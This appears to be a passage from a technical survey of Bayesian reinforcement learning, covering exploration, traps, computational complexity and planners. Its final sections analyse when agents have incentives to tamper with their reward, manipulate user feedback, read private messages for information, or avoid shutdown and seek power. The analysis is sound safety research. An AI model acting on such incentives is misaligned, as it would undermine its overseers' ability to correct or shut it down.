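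*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that is more likely to set out on an expedition the more it expects to learn from it. Inq has a stronger guarantee. If its horizon is bounded, its shortfall itself goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter had proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can do this, so Inq has to randomise. It also explored effectively in experiments with small classes of environments. It is an open question whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can match Inq's guarantee.

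### Why Thompson sampling works

Thompson sampling explores without any separate drive to learn. In Leike's version, the agent draws an environment from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon before it draws again. Over time, the horizon covers a growing share of the remaining discount weight. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every environment to which the prior gives positive weight. He calls this *asymptotic optimality in mean*, and the proof requires no special discount function.

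He explains this informally by grouping the candidates according to the value they predict. Some have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment, so drawing one of these is harmless. Others predict more value than the agent can get in the true environment. If the agent draws one of them, it earns less than predicted and the candidate loses weight. The remaining candidates predict too little. An agent that draws one of these may see just what the candidate predicted and learn nothing, which is how the Bayes-optimal agent gets stuck. But the sampling agent also keeps drawing candidates with good policies, because the posterior on the true environment doesn't go to zero. It then earns more than the pessimistic candidates predicted, and they lose weight too.

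In the slot-machine example, the agent with a prior of 0.1 tries the second machine after ten draws on average. With a dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred gives it a chance to depart from π. (The informal argument works for deterministic environments. For random ones, where bad luck can look like evidence, Leike needs a different proof.)

Thompson sampling's guarantee is weaker than Inq's, because the agent may keep making bad mistakes forever as long as they become rare. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long they take to become rare. If the mixture itself is one of the candidates, as it is for AIXI's class, a designer could give it a prior weight close to 1. Thompson sampling would then usually behave like the Bayes-optimal agent for a very long time.

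Thompson sampling can also explore when a Bayes-optimal agent would not. Leike gives an example with one arm that always gives a reward slightly below 1 and n others, of which exactly one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 100 other arms, the reliable arm gives 0.99, and the agent has 100 pulls. A Bayes-optimal agent stays with the reliable arm and loses a total of 1 compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries the other arms until it finds the best one, which takes about 50 pulls on average, and so loses about 50.

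### When mistakes can be undone

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, whereas regret, undiscounted here, counts losses from the start. Leike connects them through *recoverability*, which compares an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy with one that behaves optimally throughout. An environment is recoverable if the difference between the values they can expect after step t goes to zero as t grows.

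Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average loss per step goes to zero. Thompson sampling is such a policy, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment with positive prior weight. Both results require that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

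A constant γ meets these conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose the agent goes ten steps without reward after every mistake before it is back on course. With γ = 0.9, those ten steps contain 65% of the remaining value, however old the agent is. Leike suggests discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t, which make the agent more patient as it gets older. With these weights, the same ten steps contain about 5% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and about 0.5% at step one million. With a growing horizon like this, a finite environment is recoverable if the agent can always get from any state to any other that matters.

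Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality, though. Suppose one arm pays 0, another pays 1, and a policy pulls the bad arm only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret over the first million steps is 20. But with a constant γ, its value is below the optimal value by at least a fixed amount at each of these infinitely many steps, so the gap does not converge to zero.

### Traps

Some mistakes can't be undone. For example, whatever the agent does, its regret grows linearly in at least one of the two environments whose best first actions are opposite.

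Exploration becomes dangerous in such environments. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step and can press a button once. The button either raises its reward to 0.9 per step forever or ends all reward immediately, and the agent gives the good outcome a probability of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, pressing is worth 0.9 and not pressing is worth 6. The Bayes-optimal agent would press only if the probability were above 2/3, compared with 2/17 for the slot machine, where a bad result meant one poor pull. A Thompson sampler that draws before each step presses with probability 0.1 each time. It learns nothing until it presses, so it eventually presses with probability 1. Its average value is 3.3, and if the prior is accurate, nine in ten such agents eventually lose all further reward.

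The ruined agents still count as asymptotically optimal because, once no action can earn anything, every action is the best available and the shortfall is zero. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with this summary of the dilemma: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." BayesExp has the same problem. Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

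Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They show that an asymptotically optimal agent must "try everything" infinitely often, so for every conceivable event, it eventually either causes the event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is its own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. They note that the term doesn't suit an agent that only plays chess and never had the means to destroy itself. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the agent can never count on near-maximal reward forever, because it could then safely stop exploring. Even without this assumption, the result covers all existing asymptotically optimal agents.

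This makes the Bayes-optimal agent's reluctance to explore look more reasonable. An agent that refuses to press the button is relying on its only protection, which is what it believes before it acts. That protection is only as good as its prior. If the prior gives the good outcome a probability of 0.7, the Bayes-optimal agent also presses the button, and it can't recover if the button is bad. A good prior can also help the agent learn about traps from harmless experience. For example, a robot whose candidate environments all include some form of gravity can learn from dropping off a low kerb what would happen if it went off a cliff. An agent that must be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments can't treat this kind of inference as a reason to stop exploring, because some computable environment has treasure at the bottom of the cliff.

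### Asking for help

An agent can avoid some traps if somebody else already knows where they are. In 2019 Kosoy proposed *delegative reinforcement learning*, where the agent may let an advisor make individual decisions. Modified Thompson sampling chooses the actions, and another routine decides which of them to delegate. For finite MDPs and finitely many hypotheses, Kosoy proved a regret bound that holds even in environments with traps. The advisor has to avoid the traps and sometimes take the good actions, because otherwise the agent has nothing to learn from.

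In 2020, Michael Cohen and Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that, much like a maxmin agent, chooses the policy with the best worst case across the set of candidates it finds most probable. Such an agent explores even less than a Bayes-optimal one, so Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, who might be a person. They proved, under an assumption about the class of candidates, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any event of a kind that has never happened before. In the long run it also does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. But if the mentor never tries the second slot machine, the agent may never try it either.

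## The cost of solving the belief process

Most of the Bayes-optimal agents discussed so far had easy calculations because they faced only one or two unknowns. With more unknowns, the belief process soon becomes too large for any computer to solve exactly, so even if learning is planning, as Asmuth and Littman hold, the planning may take longer than the agent has. Under the universal prior, no program can solve the belief process exactly.

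### Counting hyperstates

Suppose an agent has two slot machines that each pay 1 or 0 at an unknown rate. Its hyperstate consists of four counts, the successes and failures on each machine. Ten pulls can produce about a million different histories, but the order of the results doesn't affect the belief, and four counts can add up to 10 in only 286 ways. With ten machines there are twenty counts, and the number of possible combinations of counts grows much faster with the number of pulls.

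| Machines | Possible records after 10 pulls | After 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 | 286 | 176,851 |
| 10 | 20,030,010 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

A computer that processed a billion records per second would need more than 150,000 years for the last entry. Discounting lets the agent plan fewer steps ahead, but the number of records remains too large. With γ = 0.9, an agent that plans only 44 steps ahead on ten machines still faces about 6 × 10¹⁵ possible records.

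An agent usually has to keep far more counts for an MDP than for a set of slot machines. On a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, an agent whose prior allows any move to lead to any cell needs 25 · 4 · 25 = 2,500 counts.

### An index for independent machines

The agent can avoid this growth in one large family of problems, discounted bandit problems. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed how to solve them one machine at a time. The *Gittins index* of a machine is the fixed payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and pulling the machine at least once, then switching to the payment whenever it likes.

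Consider a lever that pays 1 on every pull with probability p and otherwise never pays. If λ is the index, the two offers are equally good when

λ/(1 − γ) = p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · γλ/(1 − γ),

which gives λ = p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.9, a lever with p = 0.2 has an index of 0.714, and one with p = 0.1 has an index of 0.526. If the agent has both of these and a lever that always pays 0.5, it should try the 0.714 lever first. If that one is dead, it should try the 0.526 lever, and it should settle for 0.5 only if both are dead. Each index comes from a calculation that ignores the other levers.

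Gittins proved that always pulling the machine with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if γ is constant, the machines are independent, and a machine changes only when the agent pulls it. A machine pulled up to 100 times has 5,151 possible records, so for ten machines with the same prior, a table of 5,151 indices can replace the 5 × 10²¹ joint records.

In 1992, Richard Weber published a short proof that always playing the machine with the highest index is optimal. In the proof, a casino charges a fee for each pull, initially equal to the machine's index, so that the best a player can expect on that machine is to break even. If bad results push the index below the fee, the casino lowers the fee to match, and it never raises a fee. No player can then expect to earn more than the fees they pay. A player who always picks the highest index breaks even on average, because they never leave a machine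 while its index is above its fee. They also pay the largest fees first, which maximises the expected discounted total of the fees. Their expected discounted rewards equal this total, so no other policy can earn more on average.

The proof assumes that the agent can pull any lever at any step. Suppose instead that the 0.714 lever is in a room on the left, and a room on the right has ten levers with p = 0.19 and an index of 0.701 each. The agent starts in a hall one step from either room, so going from one room to the other takes two steps. Counted from the agent's arrival, going left first is worth about 5.9 and going right first is worth about 6.8, because the agent can try ten good levers there without walking. The agent therefore shouldn't start with the lever that has the highest index. In an MDP, every action can change the state and therefore which unknowns the agent can investigate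 next, so in general it can't value each unknown separately. The index also fails if the levers are related, since pulling one then changes the agent's belief about the others.

### The hardest cases

Complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve the hardest instances of a problem grow with their size. *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. *PSPACE* contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. A *PSPACE-complete* problem is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, and most researchers believe that no such problem can be solved in polynomial time.

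Finding the best policy for a known MDP with finitely many states is in P. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether some policy for a finite-horizon POMDP reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete, where the number of steps counts towards the problem's size. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later showed that with an infinite horizon the question is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case. With discounting, a program can still approximate the value by ignoring everything after some distant step (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, 2026).

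These results don't settle how hard the belief process is to solve when the environment is unknown. An unknown environment stays fixed, unlike the hidden state in a general POMDP, which keeps changing, so planning might be easier.

A prior over environments doesn't make finite-horizon planning easy in the worst case. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, studied how to manage a threatened population of Gouldian finches in northern Australia. Four experts each supplied a model of how the birds would respond to actions such as controlling feral cats. The manager could see the state of the population but not which model was right, so the belief process had four candidates. Chadès and colleagues call such problems *hidden-model MDPs* and prove that they are PSPACE-complete.

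The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be PSPACE-hard. A player must identify which of several possibilities is true by asking a limited number of questions from a list. Each answer rules out some possibilities, and the best next question depends on the answers so far. Any such puzzle can be written as a hidden-model MDP in which the possibilities are the candidate environments and the questions are actions. An agent that could always solve the belief process quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

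An assistant that doesn't know what its user wants faces the same difficulty. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* shows that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon, even if the domain is deterministic.

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) helps explain why an unknown environment makes an MDP so much harder. For some classes of problem, drawing an environment at random from the class gives another problem in the same class. This is true of *blind* MDPs, where the agent never observes anything, because the identity of the environment can be treated as another hidden part of the state. It is also true of POMDPs with deterministic transitions and observations, because the draw can be part of the random starting state. Both kinds of problem are NP-complete (*NP* lies between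 P and PSPACE) whether there is one environment or several. A random draw from a class of MDPs is not itself an MDP, because the agent in an MDP sees the whole state, and here it can't see which environment was drawn. With several environments, the complexity of MDPs rises from P to PSPACE-complete.

Bovy and colleagues judge a policy by its value in the worst environment, which doesn't require a prior. Their results suggest that an agent can't save effort by giving up its prior, at least in the worst case. Brice and colleagues prove that the worst-environment problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the agent can't see the state either. With n environments, the agent never needs to randomise among more than n deterministic policies.

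The problem remains hard even when we consider only simpler policies. A doctor might have several published models of how blood pressure and cholesterol affect a patient's risk, give each model a weight, and look for a treatment rule that depends only on the patient's current state and age. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton show in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* that finding the rule with the best weighted average performance across the models is NP-hard.

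| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Known MDP | in P |
| POMDP, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP, infinite horizon, exact value | undecidable |
| Unknown MDP from a finite list, prior average, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Unknown MDP from a finite list, worst case, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Unknown MDP from a finite list, prior average, policy ignores history | at least NP-hard |

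### Where a fixed environment does help

No program can decide in general whether an agent in a POMDP can make its chance of achieving a goal, such as eventually reaching a certain state, as close to 1 as it likes. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee et al., 2025) shows that a program can decide this when the true environment never changes and the only hidden thing is which one on a finite list it is. The agent must be able to succeed whichever environment it is in. For any fixed number of environments, the decision takes polynomial time.

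Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, extend this to an agent with a prior over the environments. The prior doesn't change whether near-certain success is possible, since an agent that fails noticeably in any environment with positive weight can't have an average near 1. They also give a method for approximating any lower value, which works because evidence about a fixed environment accumulates. In one of their examples, a deck has two types of card, one twice as common as the other, and the player can draw and replace cards before guessing which is more common. Each card doubles the odds in favour of its own type. From even odds, one hypothesis falls below 1% after about 21 draws on average.

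The method plans ahead until the probability of some candidate environment falls below a small threshold, then drops that candidate and continues with the rest. Dropping a candidate with probability 0.01 changes the chance of success by at most 0.01. When only one candidate is left, the problem is an ordinary MDP. This wouldn't work in a general POMDP, because the hidden state can change after the agent has identified it.

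The method can still take exponential time. Bordais and Raskin show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the value to arbitrary precision, even with only two environments. Their results concern the probability of reaching a goal, not discounted reward. With discounted reward, a program can approximate the value in either kind of problem by ignoring rewards in the distant future.

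Worst-case results also don't show that a typical problem is hard. Chadès and colleagues compared a general exact POMDP solver with one that uses the fact that the manager can see the population. On a version of the finch problem with 81 visible states and two candidate models, the general solver took 704 seconds to plan four steps ahead, and the specialised one took 0.59 seconds. On a version with two states and four models, the general solver took 349 seconds to plan five steps ahead, and the specialised one took 107.

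In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh (2022) look for a measure that separates easy belief processes from hard ones. Their *information horizon* is the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know the true environment, whatever policy it follows. From then on it can use the optimal policy for that environment, which it can compute beforehand. Suppose there are 10 physical states, 4 actions, 5 candidate environments and 1,000 distinguishable beliefs, and the agent acts for 1,000 steps. By their formulas, planning over all the hyperstates takes on the order of 2 billion operations. If the information horizon is 20 steps, the figure drops to about 42 million.

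The definition is so strict that the information horizon of the two-machine problem is infinite, because an agent that always pulls the safe machine never learns anything about the other one. The horizon is also infinite if every candidate gives every observation a nonzero probability, since the agent then never becomes completely certain.

Arumugam and Singh also reduce the number of beliefs by rounding each one to the nearest member of a finite set, at most δ away in total variation. They prove that for an agent that acts for H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most 4δ(H − 1)H² relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. When H = 10, this bound is below 1 only if δ is less than 1/3,600, which takes about 1,800 beliefs for two candidates. For n candidates the number grows roughly like (1/δ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the guarantee soon requires too many beliefs to be practical.

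### Mixtures that no program can compute

So far the candidates have come from finite lists. If each environment on such a list is computable, the mixture is computable too, because a program can run the candidates and average their predictions. The mixture under the universal prior is not computable.

To see why, suppose a program could compute a mixture ξ that gave positive weight to every computable environment. Another program could then generate a sequence of 0s and 1s by computing ξ's forecast at each step and outputting a symbol to which ξ gives a probability of at most 0.6. (There is always such a symbol, and a rough calculation is enough to find it.) After t steps, ξ has given the sequence a probability of at most 0.6ᵗ. But the sequence is itself a computable environment, so it has some positive weight w in ξ, and by dominance ξ must always give it a probability of at least w. Since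 0.6ᵗ eventually falls below any positive w, a mixture over all computable environments cannot itself be a computable environment.

Leike and Hutter worked out what this means for planning. In a known computable environment with a constant γ, a program can find a near-optimal policy. It looks ahead until the remaining discount weight is negligible, estimates the value of each action closely enough, and picks one with the highest estimate. This could take an astronomically long time, but the program will finish.

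A near-optimal version of AIXI is only *limit-computable*. As with a reflective oracle, a program's guesses eventually stop changing, but nothing indicates when this has happened. This is because each of AIXI's predictions is a ratio of two probabilities. A program can approximate both probabilities from below by running more candidate programs for longer, but the ratio may go up or down as they rise, so there is no way to tell how close the approximation is. Exactly optimal AIXI isn't even limit-computable.

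This weakens the claim that a prior makes the environment known. An agent with ten candidate MDPs knows its mixture in the sense that it can calculate any probability it needs, given enough time. An agent with the universal prior has a precise definition of its mixture but no procedure for calculating the probabilities to a stated accuracy. Hutter's theorems about AIXI still hold, but they describe an agent that can't run on any computer.

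### Searching by simulation

For smaller priors, approximate planners have done well for more than a decade. BAMCP, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, builds a tree of possible futures by simulation. Each simulation draws one environment from the agent's current posterior and plays through an episode in it. Where the tree already has data, the planner chooses actions with a rule like UCB, so it also tries actions that few simulations have taken. Beyond the edge of the tree, it uses a default policy that takes little compute. It then uses the resulting reward to update the averages for the actions it took.

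The planner saves a great deal of time by never applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. It doesn't need to, because the simulations that reach any point in the tree already include each possible environment in about the proportion Bayes' rule would give. Suppose a slot machine is equally likely to be good, with a success rate of 0.9, or bad, with a rate of 0.2. Of 1,000 simulations that pull it first, about 500 use a good machine, and about 450 of those succeed. About 100 of the 500 that use a bad machine also succeed. Among the simulations that continue after a success, 450 out of 550, or 0.818, therefore have a good machine, which matches Bayes' rule. Guez and colleagues prove that this holds throughout the tree, and that with enough simulations the planner's estimates converge to nearly the Bayes-optimal value.

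BAMCP was compared with seven other methods, most of them Bayesian, on standard test problems. It had between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds to plan each step.

| Problem | Steps | Total reward, BAMCP | Total reward, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two loops, 9 states | 1,000 | 387.6 | 386 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1,000 | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 2,000 | 32.7 | 21.8 |
| Maze with three flags, 264 states | 20,000 | 965.2 | 817.6 |

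The lead is barely larger than the margin of error on the loops but substantial on the larger grid. In the maze, the planner ran 35 times faster when it sampled only the parts of an environment that a simulation visited. This also let it plan on an infinite grid, where sampling a complete environment would never finish.

BAMCP outscored its rivals, but the scores don't show how close it came to Bayes-optimal, since nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal score for the maze. For bandits, the Gittins index allows a direct comparison. In one test with γ = 0.95, an agent could take a safe 0.5 or pull a machine with an average success rate of 17/36, or 0.472. The machine's index is 0.5044, so the agent should pull it, but pulling is worth 10.088 and starting with the safe option is worth 10.0836. Guez and colleagues report that BAMCP converges slowly in such close cases, where a mistake also loses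 very little reward. A more serious weakness is that the search rule has no useful guarantee after a limited number of simulations. If the best policy lies behind a series of actions that look poor, the planner can miss it for a very long time.

### Training a network to explore

BAMCP plans again at every step. Another approach does most of the computation in advance by training a neural network with memory on many tasks drawn from the prior. The network is trained to maximise its average return across tasks, the same quantity that a Bayes-optimal policy maximises. Its memory has to serve as the belief, because nothing else carries information from one step to the next.

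In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested such networks on prediction and bandit problems for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agent. The researchers also compared the networks' internal states with that agent's beliefs and found that each could approximately simulate the other. This is good evidence that training can approximately solve a small belief process without anyone writing down Bayes' rule. The evidence covers only tasks from the training distribution, and the same check isn't possible for problems whose solution is unknown.

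Large language models also learn from the history they are given, but their main training is to predict text. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Google's Gemma 2 family on bandit problems. The models tended to settle early on the best action they had tried and leave others untested. They often described a sensible exploration strategy but then failed to follow it. Further training by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more. These models were fairly small even for 2025, so their failures may not carry over to current systems.

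## Which results about known environments carry over

Even if an agent could solve its belief process exactly, with unlimited computation, a theorem about known environments might not apply to it. Theorems that hold for every environment do apply, because the mixture is itself an environment. But a theorem that assumes a special property may fail, because the mixture can lack that property even if every candidate environment has it. Theorems about how well an agent does in the true environment also require the agent to learn.

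### Results that hold in every environment

If rewards are bounded and discounted and the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, every environment has an optimal policy. The mixture is itself an environment, so a Bayes-optimal policy exists. On the two-lever machine with a prior of 0.2 on B paying, that policy is to try B once, then stay with B if it pays and switch to A if it doesn't. This policy has a value of 5.6.

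Similarly, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that plans only 44 steps ahead loses at most about 0.1 in any environment, so it loses at most that much in the mixture. (A program can only carry out this plan if it can compute the mixture, which it can't under the universal prior.)

Textbooks often prove the existence of optimal policies for finite MDPs only. Most belief processes have infinitely many hyperstates, so they require the more general theorem.

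### Results that need a special property

In a known finite MDP, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. The two-lever machine has one state, so a policy that depends only on the state must pull B with some fixed probability q on every step. Its value under the prior of 0.2 is 5 − 3q, which is at most 5. The Bayes-optimal policy has value 5.6 because it uses the results of earlier pulls of B. This theorem about known MDPs fails for the mixture if "state" means the physical state, but holds if it means the hyperstate.

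| Property of every candidate | Does the belief process have it? |
|---|---|
| Bounded rewards | Yes |
| Markov in the physical state | No, but it is Markov in the hyperstate |
| Finitely many states | Usually not, unless the agent acts for a limited number of steps |
| Deterministic transitions | No, because the agent can't predict what an untested lever will do |
| Ergodic | Usually not |

Ergodicity fails because the agent can't unlearn. Two slot machines with unknown success rates form an ergodic MDP with one state, whatever the rates are. The agent's hyperstate consists of the counts of each machine's successes and failures. Every pull adds one to a count, so no hyperstate repeats. Beliefs can sometimes return to an earlier value. For example, if a machine's success rate is either 1/4 or 3/4, a success followed by a failure restores the original belief. But an agent that starts at even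 odds and keeps pulling has only a 1/2 chance of ever returning to them, so it eventually leaves them for good.

This matters for theorems that require repeated visits. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, converges in a finite MDP if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and adjusts its estimates in suitably shrinking steps. An agent with one life can't do this for hyperstates that never recur, but a designer can avoid the problem by simulating many lives drawn from the prior. Hutter's self-optimising theorem isn't affected, because it requires each candidate environment to be ergodic, not the belief process.

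Recent work on world models shows that whether a result carries over can depend on what its proof uses. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals in a fully observed environment, one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) explains that this argument fails when the agent can't see the full state, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour. The paper's replacement argument uses the agent's predictions instead of the physical state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related theorem to partial observability much more easily, because the proof uses only the success probabilities of optimal policies on certain goals.

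An unknown transition rule is a kind of hidden state, so the same difficulty arises. An agent that thinks a machine's success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2 will bet on a single pull just like an agent that is certain the rate is 0.55. The two agents will bet differently on two successes in a row, because the uncertain one gives that event a probability of 0.425 and the certain one gives it 0.3025. Even then, an observer learns from the bets only what the agent believes about the machine, and that belief may be false.

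### Results about the true environment

An optimal agent in a known environment earns the highest value available there. In the mixture, the Bayes-optimal agent instead earns the highest average value under its prior. Any conclusion about the true environment also requires a prior that gives that environment positive probability (a grain of truth) and a theorem showing that the agent learns enough.

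A Bayes-optimal agent may give up on a good slot machine forever after one unlucky pull, which an agent that knew the machine was good would never do. Even where Hutter's self-optimising theorem applies, only the average loss per step goes to zero, but the original claim was about every step.

The Bayes-optimal policy can also lack a property that the optimal policy has in every candidate environment. The seller with three prices is an example. If she knew which of her two hypotheses was true, she would never charge the middle price. But when she thinks they are equally likely, the high and low prices each have an expected immediate profit of −1 and the middle price has 0. If she is impatient, her best policy is therefore to charge the middle price, which is optimal under neither hypothesis. Results about AI agents' incentives may likewise not carry over to agents that are uncertain about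 their environment, because researchers usually prove them for agents that know it.

### Reward tampering with unknown dynamics

An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces it, for example by editing the program that computes the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs with a node for each decision, reward and other relevant variable. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

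An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. However capable the agent is, influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an instrumental goal, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another, and the actual influence may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals.

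Most of their diagrams assume that the agent knows the transition rule. To represent an agent that doesn't know it, they add a node for a hidden parameter, give it a prior, and draw an arrow from it to each state that depends on the rule. No dotted arrow leads from the parameter to a decision, because the agent can't see the parameter. They leave the parameter out to keep the diagrams simple, remarking that it "can always be introduced".

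The step is sound for the causal paths it doesn't change. No arrow leads into the hidden parameter, so no path from a decision can run through it, and the agent can't have an instrumental goal to change the rule. But the step also requires new dotted arrows into each decision. An agent that knows the rule needs only the current state to choose well, but when the rule is unknown, earlier states, actions and rewards all carry information about it, so each decision depends on the whole history. Variables that had no path to a later reward can therefore gain one through the agent's future decisions.

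Suppose a robot can reach a diamond worth 1 through either of two gates, but one is jammed and the robot has time to try only one. It can switch on a lamp that shows which gate is jammed, which reduces its reward by 0.1. A robot that already knows which gate is jammed has no use for the lamp. A robot that thinks each gate is equally likely to be jammed expects 0.5 without the lamp and 0.9 with it, so it switches the lamp on. The light doesn't change the gates or the diamond, and it affects the reward only through the robot's choice of gate.

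According to Everitt and colleagues, if every path from a variable to a reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental goal in influencing that variable is to make it more informative about something else. The guarantees for known environments therefore still hold in a slightly weaker form. Where there was no path before, adding the hidden parameter can create only an incentive to gather information.

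That incentive can be measured. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say an agent has an incentive to observe a variable if seeing it before deciding would strictly increase the agent's expected reward. They prove a graphical test for this incentive in single decisions. The test checks whether the variable could still provide information about a reward the decision affects, given everything the agent already observes. For example, a system that recommends how much a user should eat would benefit from knowing how active the user is. If it already has the user's step count, it gains nothing from an estimate of walking distance calculated from those steps. In the two-pull problem, learning which kind of machine it faces increases the uncertain agent's expected reward by 0.255, while an agent that already knows gains nothing.

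The same reasoning applies to an agent that doesn't know its intended reward function. Suppose a user gives a robot feedback about whether to collect rocks or diamonds. If the feedback reprograms the function that computes the robot's reward, it can affect the reward without going through the robot's later actions, and the robot may gain by manipulating it. If the robot's objective is instead the intended function, which it can't see or change, feedback matters only as evidence about that function. The robot then has reason to make the feedback more informative and no reason to forge it. It might still seek information in unwelcome ways, such as reading the user's private messages.

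The hidden parameter can represent uncertainty about probabilities, but it accounts for uncertainty about causal arrows only if the diagram includes those arrows. Suppose that in 99 of 100 candidate environments the robot can't reach the computer that stores its reward function, but in the remaining one it can. The diagram for the mixture needs an arrow for that one environment, which may open a path from the robot's decisions through the stored function to its reward. Proving that the other 99 have no such path therefore doesn't rule out tampering. The designer has to check the combined diagram, including every causal route that is possible under the prior.

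### Power-seeking when the agent is uncertain

The best-known theorems about AI agents' incentives concern power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines a state's power as, roughly, the optimal value an agent can get from there, averaged across many reward functions. The paper studies finite MDPs in which the agent knows the transition rule and acts optimally. It takes any reward function and considers every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Under certain conditions, if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so when an agent maximises its average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reassignments.

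For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a building, where it can choose one of three rooms and stay there. If the four outcomes have different rewards, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the ways to reassign those rewards among the outcomes.

Turner and colleagues left partial observability to future work. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a more general theory that requires neither full observability nor optimal behaviour. The Markov property isn't essential to the original argument either. For a fixed prior, each policy produces a list f of how much discounted time the agent expects to spend in each physical state. The policy's value is f · r, where r lists the rewards of those states. The best value after action a is therefore

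max of f · r over all f in F(a),

where F(a) contains the lists the agent can achieve after a, including those from policies that learn along the way. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every list in F(b) into a list in F(a). Then whenever b is strictly better than a under some rewards, making the same swaps in the rewards makes a strictly better than b. Each assignment that favours b thus has a partner that favours a, so b can't win the count.

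For the theorem to apply to the belief process, a single set of swaps has to work for the averaged lists, given what the agent can and can't find out. It isn't enough for the theorem to hold in each candidate environment.

Suppose the agent no longer knows which of the building's three doors leads to which room. It considers all six arrangements equally likely, and it can't turn back once it has chosen a door. In every arrangement, an agent that knew the doors could choose any room. If the uncertain agent enters, it has a one-third chance of each room, whichever door it chooses. No relabelling turns the certainty of shutdown into that gamble, so the condition fails.

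| Rewards of the four outcomes | Reassignments where it knows the doors | Reassignments where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One pays 1, the rest pay 0 | 3 favour entering, 1 favours shutdown | 3 favour entering, 1 favours shutdown |
| One pays 0, the rest pay 1 | 1 favours entering, 3 are ties | 1 favours entering, 3 favour shutdown |

The bottom row shows the reverse of the usual result. An agent that wants to avoid one bad outcome, and can't tell which door leads to it, prefers shutdown in three cases out of four. If there is a free map in the entrance, the agent can again choose any room, and it again prefers entering in most cases.

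Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with finite decision trees that include chance events, so his results apply directly to belief processes with finitely many steps and percepts. The probabilities in the tree are then the agent's own. He defines power as the set of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option makes available every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. Free information never shrinks this set, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney therefore counts gathering information, such as consulting the map in the entrance, among the convergent instrumental goals. He also proves that many options, such as entering the building without a map, can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals.

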